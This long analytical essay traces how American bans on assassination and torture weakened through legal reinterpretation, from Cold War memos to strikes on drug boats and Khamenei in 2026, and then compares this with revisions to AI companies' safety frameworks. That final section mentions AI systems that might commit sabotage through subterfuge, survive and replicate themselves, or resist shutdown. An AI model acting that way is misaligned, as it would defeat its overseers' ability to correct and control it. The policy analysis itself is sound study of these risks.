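If all four premises hold, even a person who thinks A is right in itself has a reason to refuse it. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* claims only that one step makes another more likely, so A need not logically imply B or make it inevitable. Replying that a principled line separates the two cases is not enough, because Volokh asks whether other people will later draw the line there.

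The third premise is the hardest to establish. When Volokh applies his method to the fear that gun registration will lead to confiscation, he lists six ways it might happen and finds only two fairly plausible. His analysis is also about voters, legislators and judges, and he says only that much of it may apply to executive decisions. It should apply more easily there in one respect, because a president and a few lawyers can permit both A and B without winning a vote on either, so fewer people have to change their minds.

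Suppose that each step keeps 90 percent of the protection left by the step before. After two steps, 81 percent of the original protection remains. About 59 percent remains after five steps and about 35 percent after ten. At each step, people have to accept losing only a tenth of what remains, which would look very different from a proposal to remove 65 percent at once. The losses also shrink when measured against the original protection, from 10 percentage points at the first step to less than 4 at the tenth.

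Nobody can measure protection this way, and the result depends heavily on the rate. If each step kept 99 percent of the protection, ten steps would keep about 90 percent. The same multiplication also makes confident predictions of disaster less credible. If each of ten steps has a 90 percent chance of following the one before, the chance that all ten happen is again about 35 percent. A forecast of a long slide therefore deserves more doubt than an account of one that has already happened.

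People may also judge a step by comparing it with the other options. Volokh cites an experiment in which half of the subjects preferred a mid-priced camera to a cheap one. When the experimenters added an expensive model, subjects favored the mid-priced camera over the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. Similarly, a killing that looked extreme when the only alternative was not to kill may look moderate once officials have carried out some killings and proposed others that go further.

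### Who may be killed, 2011 to 2026

On September 30, 2011, an American drone strike in Yemen killed Anwar al-Awlaki, a US citizen who had become a propagandist and, according to the government, an operational leader for al-Qaeda. The Office of Legal Counsel had approved the killing in July 2010 in an opinion by David Barron, which a court made public in 2014. Barron started from the government's existing case for striking foreign members of al-Qaeda and asked whether citizenship changed the answer. He concluded that it did not, because Congress had authorized force against the group and the law against murdering Americans abroad did not forbid a lawful act of war. He drew on a 2004 Supreme Court ruling that the government could detain a citizen who had fought for the enemy. The Court had required a hearing for the detainee, which is impossible after a killing. It had not required a hearing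 before a capture on the battlefield, but al-Awlaki was not on a conventional battlefield. His father had sued to stop the killing, with the help of civil liberties groups. In December 2010 a federal judge dismissed the suit, holding that the father had no standing and that the elected branches had to decide the question.

Congress had authorized the president to fight the group al-Awlaki belonged to, but it had not authorized war against Iran. On January 3, 2020, an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, a general in Iran's armed forces, near Baghdad's airport. The first Trump administration said it had acted in self-defense against imminent attacks, but quickly stopped claiming they were imminent. The U.S. State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) instead justifies the strike by earlier events, including a December 2019 rocket attack that killed an American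 contractor, and by plans for further attacks. This is close to the "continuing threat" that Hays Parks described in 1989. Usher argues in *Killing Khamenei* (2026) that the Parks memorandum covers Soleimani, since he was a military commander with a well-documented part in attacks on Americans. Agnes Callamard, then the UN's expert on extrajudicial killings, found that the United States had not produced enough evidence of an imminent threat.

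In September 2025 the American military began destroying boats that it said were carrying drugs. The next month the administration told Congress that the country was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, which it had designated as terrorist organizations. That argument came from the war on al-Qaeda, in which the government had claimed the right to kill members of an armed group far from any battlefield. But Congress had voted for force against al-Qaeda after an attack that killed almost 3,000 people, and it had not voted for a war on smugglers, whom the United States ordinarily arrests and tries. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, said the strikes violated human rights law. In October the Senate rejected a resolution to stop the strikes by 51 votes to 48.

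The US strike that killed six people on an alleged drug boat on November 30, 2026, was the 73rd the military had disclosed, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). Southern Command, which runs the campaign, called the dead "narco-terrorists" but gave no names or nationalities. Another strike on December 5 brought the Associated Press's count of the dead to at least 248, according to Inquisitr's *US military strike kills 2 aboard alleged drug boat in Caribbean* (2026). Officials have not shown that they knew whom they were killing, so these are not targeted killings in the strict sense. They look more like the drone program's signature strikes, but against suspected criminals instead of suspected militants.

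Israel killed several of Iran's top commanders at the start of a twelve-day war in June 2025. President Trump vetoed an Israeli plan to kill Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, as well, according to unnamed American officials. On February 28, 2026, at the start of a new war, Israeli aircraft struck Khamenei's compound in Tehran and killed him, using American intelligence about his location. The head of the Revolutionary Guards, the defense minister and the army's chief of staff died with him. On March 17 Israel killed Ali Larijani, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, who had been negotiating indirectly with Washington. During the campaign, the Israeli defense minister, Israel Katz, announced that the military could kill any senior Iranian official without further approval from civilian leaders.

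In a letter of March 10, the American ambassador to the UN defended the war as self-defense and collective self-defense of Israel (McBrien 2026, *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on 'Operation Epic Fury' to UNSC*). On April 21 Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser, argued at length that the war continued a years-long armed conflict, so the United States did not have to show that an attack was imminent. He relied on a 2016 speech by Brian Egan, one of his predecessors, who had said that a state lawfully fighting an armed group need not reassess before every action whether that group is about to attack. Rubinstein added one sentence extending this principle to a conflict with another state. He listed the killing of Soleimani among earlier American acts of self-defense but did not mention the killing of Khamenei.

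UN Secretary-General António Guterres condemned the strikes on Iran as violations of the UN Charter, according to JURIST's *No Authorization, No Imminence, No Plan* (2026). Dawn's *Are US attacks on Iran, assassination of Khamenei legal?* reported that Britain and Spain limited the use of their bases. Lawyers also disputed the claim of a continuing conflict. In June 2025, the American defense secretary had announced a ceasefire and "the end of the 12-day war", according to a critique in Just Security.

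### Between Israel and the United States

In July 2001, as Israel stepped up its killings of Palestinian militants, the American ambassador, Martin Indyk, said on Israeli television that his government was "very clearly on the record as against targeted assassinations" and called them extrajudicial killings. In a poll the next month, 68 percent of Americans disapproved of the Israeli policy. In November 2002 the CIA carried out its strike in Yemen, and a State Department spokesman had to explain why Washington still objected when Israel did something similar. *How Norms Die* traces how the objection faded. The State Department's annual human rights reports had listed targeted killings among Israel's serious abuses, but the 2004 report moved them to a longer list of Israeli and Palestinian cases of excessive force.

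Israel developed a targeted killing policy much like the one the United States later adopted. After a sniper killed the Fatah activist Thabet Thabet in December 2000, Israeli leaders set up a procedure for approving targets and defended the policy openly, including in court. The human rights group B'Tselem counted 232 Palestinians whom Israel deliberately targeted and killed between 2000 and 2008. Harold Koh's 2010 defense of American drone strikes rested on similar claims of armed conflict and self-defense.

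This shows that the two governments reasoned alike, but it doesn't show that Washington copied Israel. Both could have taken the argument from the law of war, and Parks had published an American version of it eleven years before Thabet died. The evidence of borrowing is much stronger for 2026. Rubinstein cited Israel's letter to the Security Council for the claim that its conflict with Iran had never stopped, then argued that the United States had joined that conflict to defend its ally. Usher sees Israel borrowing from the United States too. Katz's standing permission resembled the lists that American counterterrorism officials had used for years, except that it covered the government of a UN member state.

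### Whether each case stood on its own

Defenders of these killings can argue that a principle separated each case from the one before and from what the ban forbids. Matthew Waxman, a Columbia law professor who served in the Bush administration, made such a distinction in remarks that WestExec republished. He said the plots against Castro were attempts to kill a man in peacetime over political differences, whereas the strikes on al-Qaeda's leaders were based on self-defense in a war. On this view, lawyers did not loosen the rule from one case to the next but applied the same rule to different facts.

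Marko Milanovic and Michael Schmitt make a version of this argument about the 2026 American and Israeli attack on Iran in Just Security's *Was Targeting Ayatollah Khamenei and Other Iranian Leaders Lawful?*. They think the attack was plainly illegal, but that "assassination" is the wrong word for a killing in wartime, when the legal test is only whether the target is a combatant or a civilian taking a direct part in the fighting. Khamenei commanded Iran's armed forces and made detailed military decisions, so they think he was probably a lawful target. Their rule still forbids some strikes, and they have serious doubts about the legality of a reported one on the Assembly of Experts, the body that was to choose Khamenei's successor.

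A civilian loses protection only while taking part in hostilities, and Milanovic and Schmitt think the United States had no hostilities with Iran until its first strike. They suggest that an attacker might still treat leaders as participants because the leaders would be giving orders within minutes. They call the idea novel and note that an enemy could use it to justify a surprise attack on an American president. Usher objects more broadly that if constitutional command of the armed forces makes someone a target, almost every head of state is one. But he goes too far in claiming that the law plainly protected Larijani as a negotiator, because the rule he cites, from the Hague Convention of 1907, concerns an envoy who crosses the lines under a white flag.

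The distinguishing principles were real, and some were good law, but they did not last long. John Brennan's 2012 tests required a significant threat and a confident identification of the target. The military has published no evidence that it applied them to the people on the boats. Egan's rule concerned armed groups, and Rubinstein dropped that limit in one sentence. Volokh describes this pattern, in which later officials adopt the permission in an earlier case and leave out its conditions.

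Another reply is that governments sometimes reversed course. After the Beirut bombing of 1985, Reagan rescinded the authority for training Lebanese teams. American officials considered killing North Korea's leader, and in 2017 Trump called for the assassination of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, but neither killing took place. These cases count against any claim that one killing makes the next inevitable. But most of them stopped an operation without changing the legal argument for it. The self-defense theory behind the Lebanese plan reappeared in the Parks memorandum in 1989.

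The order of events also does not prove that one step caused the next. The attacks of September 11 and the invention of the armed drone would have pushed any government toward killing terrorists, whatever its lawyers had written in the 1980s. Precedent is most likely to have mattered where later officials repeated an earlier argument, as Clinton's officials did with Sofaer's and Rubinstein did with Egan's. Even then, they may have been using the argument to defend a decision they had made for other reasons.

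The killing of Khamenei is a doubtful example of one permitted case supporting the next. Trump reportedly refused it in June 2025 and supported it eight months later, though the same legal opinions existed both times. The critics in Just Security think his second administration no longer cares much about legal justification, and such an administration has little need for precedent. Rubinstein's statement appeared 52 days after the strike. The State Department posted it on its website without sending it to the press, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

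## Gradual erosion, sudden collapse or survival: what the two cases show

Christopher Kutz's *How Norms Die* describes the "swift collapse" of two stringent American norms, against assassination and torture, after the attacks of September 11, 2001. If these bans had weakened mainly through the small steps of reinterpretation, routine and precedent, they should have been weak well before officials set them aside. But Kutz writes that the day before the attacks, anyone could safely have predicted that Washington would go on pressing its allies not to torture. Within a year the CIA was torturing a prisoner at a secret site in Thailand.

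### The utilitarianism of fear

Kutz's explanation is partly about how officials reasoned. A categorical ban rules out some options, and officials choose the best of the rest. After the attacks, he argues, they considered every option and compared the American lives each would probably save with the foreign lives it would take. He calls this a "utilitarianism of fear", because panic had made every value except survival seem irrelevant.

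Once the feared event is large enough, this reasoning is incompatible with a ban. A 1 percent chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people means 1,000 expected deaths, and hardly anything done to a single prisoner could outweigh that. Kutz thinks officials went further and prioritized avoiding the worst case, so that even a very unlikely catastrophe could justify anything.

Kutz also points to who made the decisions. Professional interrogators and military lawyers were the most attached to the torture ban, but civilian leaders could work around them. Those leaders answered to voters, who feared another attack and did not share the professionals' sense of honor. He concludes that democracies are good at adopting humane rules but poor at keeping them when the public is frightened.

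The evidence that leaders sidelined the professionals is strong for torture, where the FBI withdrew and military lawyers objected in vain, but weaker for assassination. Kutz found few signs that the military resisted drone strikes. The reluctant professionals were at the CIA, whose older attitude Richard Clarke summed up as "We don't want to be involved in killing people." But leaders did not have to sideline the agency, because its own director asked for the authority to kill. Kutz also says officials made the killing policy more coolly than the torture policy. This fits the drone campaign that grew from 2008, but not the CIA's request for worldwide authority, which came four days after the September 11 attacks.

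### Slow preparation, sudden permission

| | Assassination | Torture |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers built the case | 1984 to 1989 | November 2001 to August 2002 |
| Senior officials gave permission | September 2001 | 2002 |
| Officials used it most | From 2008 | 2002 to 2004 |
| The government withdrew its legal case | It has not | June 2004, in part |

On assassination, Kutz and Trenta can both be right, because Trenta describes how lawyers prepared the argument and Kutz describes the moment when officials acted on it. Bush would very likely have ordered the killing of al-Qaeda's leaders even if nobody had written the Parks memorandum. But because of the lawyers' earlier work, officials who described the killings as acts of war were repeating a published legal position.

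Torture fits the gradual account poorly, although the CIA's practices after 2001 had forerunners. Schmidt and Sikkink, in *Partners in Crime* (2018), describe how rendition changed. The Reagan administration seized people wanted for attacks on Americans and brought them to the United States for trial. The Clinton administration began sending suspects to other countries for prosecution, mostly to Egypt, which tortured and executed several of them. After 2001 the CIA moved prisoners around the world for interrogation and did much of it itself.

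Each stage plausibly made the next easier to imagine. But when American involvement in torture came to light before 2001, the government usually retreated. In the 1970s it closed a police aid program after members of Congress heard that Americans had been complicit in torture in Brazil and Uruguay. In the 1990s the Pentagon withdrew Army training manuals that condoned torture, though it disciplined nobody for writing them. These retreats left no body of published legal opinion for later officials to cite. Most of the gradual erosion came after the collapse, as methods approved for one man spread to other prisoners and then to military prisons.

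The case for killing was built slowly and is still in use. The Justice Department withdrew the 2002 torture memorandum in less than two years, though the methods stayed in use after that. Slow preparation may therefore have less effect on whether a restraint breaks than on whether the break lasts. Two cases cannot establish this, and they differ in other ways. Torture was a crime and assassination was not, and Kutz thinks drone strikes had more demonstrable security benefits.

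### Whether the bans always had exceptions

One objection to Kutz is that both norms are still in force and never collapsed, because they had always contained an unstated exception for very high stakes, which September 11 triggered. *How Norms Die: A Response*, a reply to Kutz, makes a historical version of this argument. In the nineteenth century, the great powers observed humane limits in wars against each other but suspended them against peoples they called savages. Such limits rest on reciprocity, so governments drop them when they believe they are fighting to the death or when the enemy doesn't observe them, and both conditions applied in the conflict with al-Qaeda.

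Kutz concedes that history alone cannot show whether policymakers suspended an absolute rule or applied one with a hidden exception, because both can produce the same conduct. He focuses on how decision-makers understood the bans. The legal texts were categorical, and military and FBI training taught that the torture ban was absolute. Any policymakers who privately believed in exceptions did not argue for them publicly until after the September 11 attacks. Earlier administrations that targeted Muammar Gaddafi and Saddam Hussein took care to present each attack as a special case.

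This reply is convincing for torture but not for assassination. Hays Parks had published the exceptions in 1989, with the agreement of lawyers across the government. Reciprocity doesn't explain the later killings well either. Men accused of smuggling drugs in small boats do not threaten the country's survival. Iran can retaliate against American officials, so reciprocity should have protected its leaders more than it protected a stateless militant.

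### How other governments responded

Kutz's account covers only the United States. Schmidt and Sikkink used their four measures of a norm's strength to examine whether American conduct also weakened the torture ban elsewhere.

States' belief in the torture ban held up. None withdrew from any of the three main torture treaties, and more than forty joined the UN convention after 2000, bringing its membership to 162 by 2017. Ten of the new members refused to recognize the authority of the committee that monitors the treaty, and four would not accept the treaty's definition of torture where it conflicted with their own law. The United States had set a precedent for the second kind of opt-out in 1994. But while states had rarely objected to such opt-outs before 2000, twenty-six formally objected afterward.

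Schmidt and Sikkink studied reactions using the 251,287 State Department cables that WikiLeaks released in 2010 and 2011. The cables show what officials said in private, although they include nothing classified top secret and cover some embassies thinly. Dutch diplomats raised Guantánamo at every bilateral discussion of human rights for a year. Norway's foreign minister told the American ambassador that "no one is outside the law." Some governments also took action. The Netherlands delayed deploying troops to Afghanistan for almost two and a half years because its leaders feared that captives would end up at Guantánamo. Finland delayed ratifying an extradition treaty, and Britain began requiring the American embassy to submit a request for each intelligence flight through the country. The European Union was more timid, and its first public statement, in December 2006, was an inconspicuous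 part of a longer document.

Other governments used American conduct as an excuse. A European official said Sudan had borrowed the American concept of "illegal combatants" to justify its own actions. After a coup attempt in Comoros in 2014, the authorities said they had used "enhanced interrogation techniques" on prisoners. When an American congressman threatened to write a letter protesting the jailing of Syrian dissidents, Syria's foreign minister offered to write one back about Abu Ghraib. Yet no government said the ban no longer applied or praised torture. China, Iran and Cuba said the United States had no standing to lecture others, a complaint that makes sense only if the rule is valid. Such accusations were easy to make, and some of the governments making them tortured prisoners themselves.

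To measure compliance with the torture ban, Schmidt and Sikkink used the CIRI Human Rights Data Project, which scores each country from 0 to 2 on torture every year, based on reports by Amnesty International and the State Department. The world average worsened between 1981 and 1990, when the United States was not challenging the ban, and stayed roughly flat after 2000. But forty states actively helped the CIA by seizing suspects, hosting secret prisons or torturing prisoners on its behalf. Their average torture scores were similar to other countries' before 2001 but became worse by comparison afterward.

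*Partners in Crime* extends the comparison with data on 168 countries from 1992 to 2011. Schmidt and Sikkink compared changes in the partners' human rights scores with changes in other countries' scores, controlling for armed conflict, terrorist attacks, wealth, American military aid and several other factors. Authoritarian partners did worse by about 0.29 points on an eight-point scale that combines torture, killing, disappearance and political imprisonment. Democratic partners showed no significant change.

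Helping the CIA is statistically linked to repression in general and, among authoritarian partners, to disappearances. In the *Supplementary Materials to "Partners in Crime"* (2018), Schmidt and Sikkink report no statistical support for a link to worse scores for torture or extrajudicial killing, so the widening gap in torture scores is only a pattern on a graph.

Even that link may not be causal, because the CIA did not choose its partners at random. Kenya, for example, helped the CIA from 2003, and in 2007 it sent 85 refugees with suspected terrorist links to Somalia, which handed them to Ethiopia for secret detention. Human rights reports had recorded no disappearances by Kenya in the five years before 2002. Kenya may have learned the method from the CIA, as Schmidt and Sikkink suggest, but the refugees had fled a war next door, and Kenya might have reacted harshly to that war anyway.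 Political Violence at Glance's *Security-Civil Liberties Trade-offs* (2018) adds that Britain, Poland and Romania, later partners, had abstained alongside the United States on a 1999 resolution about human rights and terrorism, so some partners may already have shared Washington's priorities. But those three are democracies, and the deterioration occurred among authoritarian states. Schmidt and Sikkink acknowledge that observational data cannot establish the cause.

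Countries continued to implement the ban more fully. The number with a standing invitation to the UN's human rights investigators rose from 32 in 2001 to 94 in 2011. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against five governments that had helped the CIA, and an Italian court convicted 23 Americans, in their absence, of kidnapping a man in Milan. According to Schmidt and Sikkink, governments resisted American policy most where officials expected to answer for complicity in court or at the polls. This counts against Kutz's pessimism about democracy, although few of these countries had suffered an attack on the scale of September 11.

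### A changed rule or a weaker one

Pratt objects to calling these cases erosion. In *Normative Transformation, Prohibitions, and International Politics*, the introduction to a 2022 book, Pratt argues instead that prohibitions change as officials try to solve practical and ethical problems together. Officials redefine what they are doing, adopt technology that gives them new choices, and form new alliances within the bureaucracy. The CIA, for example, redefined counterterrorism as paramilitary work, pushed for armed drones and found allies in the Bush administration. In the interrogation program, a supposed science of "learned helplessness" let officials describe their methods as something other than torture. Targeted killing became an established practice and spread to Britain, but coercive interrogation did neither, and the torture ban largely returned to its earlier state.

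In *Targeted Killing and Assassination* (2022), Pratt concludes that the assassination ban still exists and still shapes how the United States uses force, but now refers to something different. That is compatible with erosion, because a ban that comes to refer to fewer killings has weakened, even if everyone who applies it is sincere. Pratt is right that the ban survives in some form, because government lawyers still have to explain why a killing falls under war or self-defense. It is less clear how much that requirement restrains anyone now that the military kills people on boats without naming them.

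Mathias Großklaus, another political scientist, thinks people who talk of erosion exaggerate sudden shocks and miss slower change. He connects the assassination ban to two larger sets of ideas, state sovereignty and liberal thought, which have long been in tension. Officials can appeal to either one to reinterpret the ban, as Harold Koh's defense of drone strikes can illustrate. Sovereignty protects rulers from one another but does little for a militant without a state, and Koh's claim that singling out leaders spares other people appeals to a liberal concern for individual lives. On this reading, the ban was open to revision long before 2001. But the tension had existed for centuries, so it does not explain why the killings became frequent only after 2001.

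Percy and Sandholtz studied the bans on torture, mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare and the requirement to declare war. They think norms survive because they are embedded in larger structures of rules. This may help explain why the American bans on torture and assassination fared differently. Several treaties, a criminal statute and the courts of other countries supported the torture ban, so officials who evaded one still faced the others. The assassination ban rested mainly on one sentence in an executive order.

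Panke and Petersohn expect nearly the opposite. They argue that when challengers are strong and circumstances are changing, a precise norm disappears because nobody can reinterpret it to fit, but that a vague norm in stable circumstances survives strong challenges. The assassination ban somewhat fits their prediction. In the 1980s, officials stretched its undefined key term and left the order in place. The torture ban is a problem for their theory because it recovered, even though it was much more precise and the world's most powerful government attacked it after a shock.

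### What Americans told pollsters

Evidence about American opinion before the attacks is thin. Kutz found no poll questions about assassination in general from before September 2001. He warns that Americans who disapproved of Israel's targeted killings in an August 2001 poll may have been judging Israel's conduct toward the Palestinians. In Israel, a 2001 poll found 90 percent support for targeted killing.

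The record on torture begins in October 2001. In *U.S. Public Opinion on Torture, 2001–2009* (2010), Gronke, Rejali and colleagues collected 32 polls covering about 30,000 people. On average, 55 percent opposed torture and 41 percent favored it, although the questions generally implied that torture would produce useful information. No poll found a majority in favor until June 2009, months after President Obama had banned the CIA's interrogation methods.

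Most Americans opposed torture during the Bush years, but most also rejected an absolute ban. In a July 2004 Pew poll, 43 percent said torture was often or sometimes justified. Gronke and colleagues count the 53 percent who answered "rarely" or "never" as opponents. Kutz, citing the same poll, reports that only 32 percent said "never", and those who answered "rarely" also reject the treaty's ban, which allows no exceptions.

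Public support for torture depended heavily on how poll questions were worded. In 2004 about two-thirds of Americans accepted depriving a prisoner of sleep, but only about one in five accepted holding a prisoner's head under water. In a 2009 Gallup poll that mentioned "harsh interrogation" and named no method, 55 percent approved. Blauwkamp, Rowling and Pettit found experimentally in *Are Americans really okay with torture?* (2018) that mentioning September 11 raised support, while naming the methods lowered it. Support also differed by party. In Gallup's *Public Believes US Government Has Tortured Prisoners* (2005), 51 percent of Republicans and 27 percent of Democrats were willing to have the government torture suspects who might know of future attacks.

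Public acceptance of torture grew after the government stopped using it. By November 2009, 54 percent called it often or sometimes justified, and HuffPost reported a slight majority again in December 2014. Reuters found in March 2016 that most Americans supported torturing terrorism suspects. On targeted killing, polls after the attacks found 60 to 80 percent support for CIA "assassination" of terrorists, and a February 2014 poll found 66 percent support for drone strikes. These figures are all at least ten years old and predate the killings of Qassem Soleimani and Ayatollah Khamenei.

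Kutz's explanation fits poorly with the order of events. Voters were not calling for torture in late 2001, so officials who adopted it were not following public opinion, though they may have misread it. In a 2008 survey, the 15 percent of Americans who thought torture was often justified believed that more than a third of the public agreed with them. Gronke and colleagues suspect that Vice President Cheney and others in Washington made the same mistake, but they have no survey of officials. Kutz could still be right in a narrower sense if leaders feared what voters would do after another attack, whatever polls showed at the time.

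Nylen and Carpenter (2019), in *Questions of life and death*, suggest that polls may weaken the norms they are supposed to measure. Asking when torture would be acceptable invites people to consider an option that an intact norm would have kept out of their minds. Drone polls have a related problem, since they may leave out civilian deaths or assume that the law of war applies. Nylen and Carpenter analyzed the wording of questions asked after September 11, so their evidence is stronger on what pollsters invited people to consider than on whether answering changed anyone's mind.

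### Cases chosen by their outcome

Scholars study these two bans because the bans weakened, and that makes small steps look more dangerous than they may be. Suppose government lawyers narrow 100 restraints and five of them later collapse. A historian who studies only those five will find that narrowing came before every collapse, even though the other 95 survived.

Some limits on violence have become stronger under pressure. Kutz mentions the effort to spare civilians in aerial bombing and the norm against mutilating enemy dead. In the Second World War, an American soldier in the Pacific might write home promising someone an ear cut from a Japanese corpse, and Kutz thinks no soldier in Iraq would have written such a letter. Percy and Sandholtz also chose their cases by reputation, but this helps their argument, because they looked at norms that others had pronounced dead or dying and found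 that all of them still existed.

The evidence is also biased in the other direction. Torture and assassination caused scandals, which led to investigations, leaks and declassified files. A restraint that fades without a scandal leaves historians far fewer records, so the known cases may understate how often quiet erosion happens. Schmidt and Sikkink partly avoid this problem by including countries where nothing changed, but they measure what governments did to people, not the small legal and bureaucratic steps that came before. To estimate how often such steps end in collapse, researchers would need a list of restraints drawn up before anyone knew which ones would fail.

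## Written restraints on autonomous AI and how they have been revised

Since 2023 the leading AI companies have published safety frameworks, policies that set out the tests and safeguards required before they develop or release more capable models. Parts of these frameworks cover AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal by taking actions over many steps, such as running code or using other software. The companies have revised the frameworks repeatedly, and nobody yet knows which promises they will keep.

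### What the texts require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. One industry recommendation covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have enough access and skill at subterfuge to commit sabotage. Developers of these systems should "make a strong argument" that the systems will not commit sabotage that makes a global catastrophe substantially more likely. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it, and it writes that it "cannot commit" to following its industry recommendations unilaterally. Its firmest promises are about disclosure, and they require it to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and why it believes the benefits justify them.

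OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for a model's abilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, similarly ties safeguards to "critical capability levels". The February 2025 version added that the company's adoption of these measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

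The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The 2023 revision kept the wording on human judgment and exempted some systems that defend uncrewed vehicles from the review.

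### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. Its central consequence, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was that the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the required safety procedures. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still made this promise and defined the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

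Anthropic had been loosening parts of the policy since October 2024. The first version had treated a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help as a trigger for stricter safeguards. The second version made that ability a "checkpoint", which prompted more testing and faster preparation but no automatic change in safeguards. Anthropic said that the abilities it originally had in mind did not warrant the stricter safeguards.

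The same revision extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. In its online change log, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that its latest tests had run three days past the old deadline and that some had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the lapses harmless and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. This faintly resembles what NASA's engineers did before the Challenger disaster, but three days is a trivial delay, and Anthropic plausibly argues that rushing tests makes them worse.

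In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard by changing a footnote. The standard had excluded only one kind of insider from the threats it covered, highly sophisticated employees compromised by a foreign state. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders, on the grounds that few employees could steal a model and that theft was not the main danger at this level. Anthropic made the change in the same month that it first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect and had to start meeting the standard.

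Version 3.0 ended the promise to pause on February 24, 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned against regulation. The safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to build, since a RAND report had found security against the most capable states "currently not possible". Anthropic added that it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit.

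American officials kept the wording of the assassination ban but redefined "assassination". Anthropic instead openly repealed its promise not to proceed without certain safeguards, and it now promises to explain why the benefits of proceeding exceed the risks. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi criticized the company for giving up hard commitments but thought it more honest to break them officially than to break them silently later. Still, the change from a categorical rule to weighing risks and benefits is the second of the four transitions in Christopher Kutz's account of how norms die.

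An appendix to the current policy still contains some duty to delay "highly capable" models, a category that depends on how far AI has automated AI research. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors have contained the risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them. If one careless rival is three months behind, neither condition holds and the appendix does not require a delay. The duty therefore applies mainly where Anthropic would lose little by delaying or where everyone else is already careful. The policy does say that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and its board and an independent trust must approve any decision to proceed that relies heavily on what rivals are doing.

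The threshold for automated research also changed. The lower of two thresholds in early 2026 was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On February 10, Anthropic reported that its newest model had not crossed it but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later the rewrite dropped that threshold. The current one is crossed when models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or when AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. A July 2026 revision specified that the pace itself has to double, so even a large contribution from AI does not cross the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown from other causes.

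Anthropic's reason for the July change is that it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration, not steady progress. The February change is harder to assess because the new policy also requires regular reports on sabotage risk, whether or not a model has reached the research threshold. The definition now has practical consequences. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the research nonprofit METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the gain to AI. That estimate resembles the policy's test but does not match it, because the policy measures overall capability against a period when AI contributed little to research. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy,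 make the final judgment on such questions.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) described the April 2025 revision as the first since OpenAI introduced its framework in December 2023. Fortune (2025) reported that, under the old rule, OpenAI would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. The new version has no "low" or "medium" levels and allows OpenAI to release a model rated High if it has sufficient safeguards. The change is smaller than it appears because the old score already took safeguards into account.

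The treatment of autonomy changed more. OpenAI had tracked "model autonomy" as one of its main risk categories, but it now split the category and kept only self-improvement on the main list. Two other abilities became "research categories", which OpenAI studies but which have no release thresholds of their own. One is acting for long periods without human direction, and the other is surviving, replicating and resisting shutdown. OpenAI wrote that it did not yet understand these threats well enough to track them formally. It did require a report on safeguards against misbehavior by any model that reached High in a tracked category.

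The revision also added a section on marginal risk, the extra danger that one company's model adds to what rivals have already released. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own safeguards. It must first confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI reasons that its safeguards achieve less once an equally dangerous system is available elsewhere.

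The reasoning is sound for a single company, but it can fail when several companies use it. Once one dangerous system is available, a second adds less risk, and a third less still. Each company can truthfully report that it adds little risk while safeguards across the industry fall toward those of the least careful company. OpenAI's last condition keeps its safeguards above that level but lets them come close to it. Anthropic had put a similar exception in a footnote in October 2024, and in 2026 it rebuilt its whole policy around the problem. By then the argument about competitors had moved from a footnote to a section to the basis of a policy, whether or not the companies copied one another.

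ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the 2025 version clearly better than the old one, partly because it covered the risk of a misaligned model used inside the company. The same critique found it underspecified, with so little about how sure OpenAI must be of its safeguards that it "isn't much of a commitment".

### The pauses of 2026

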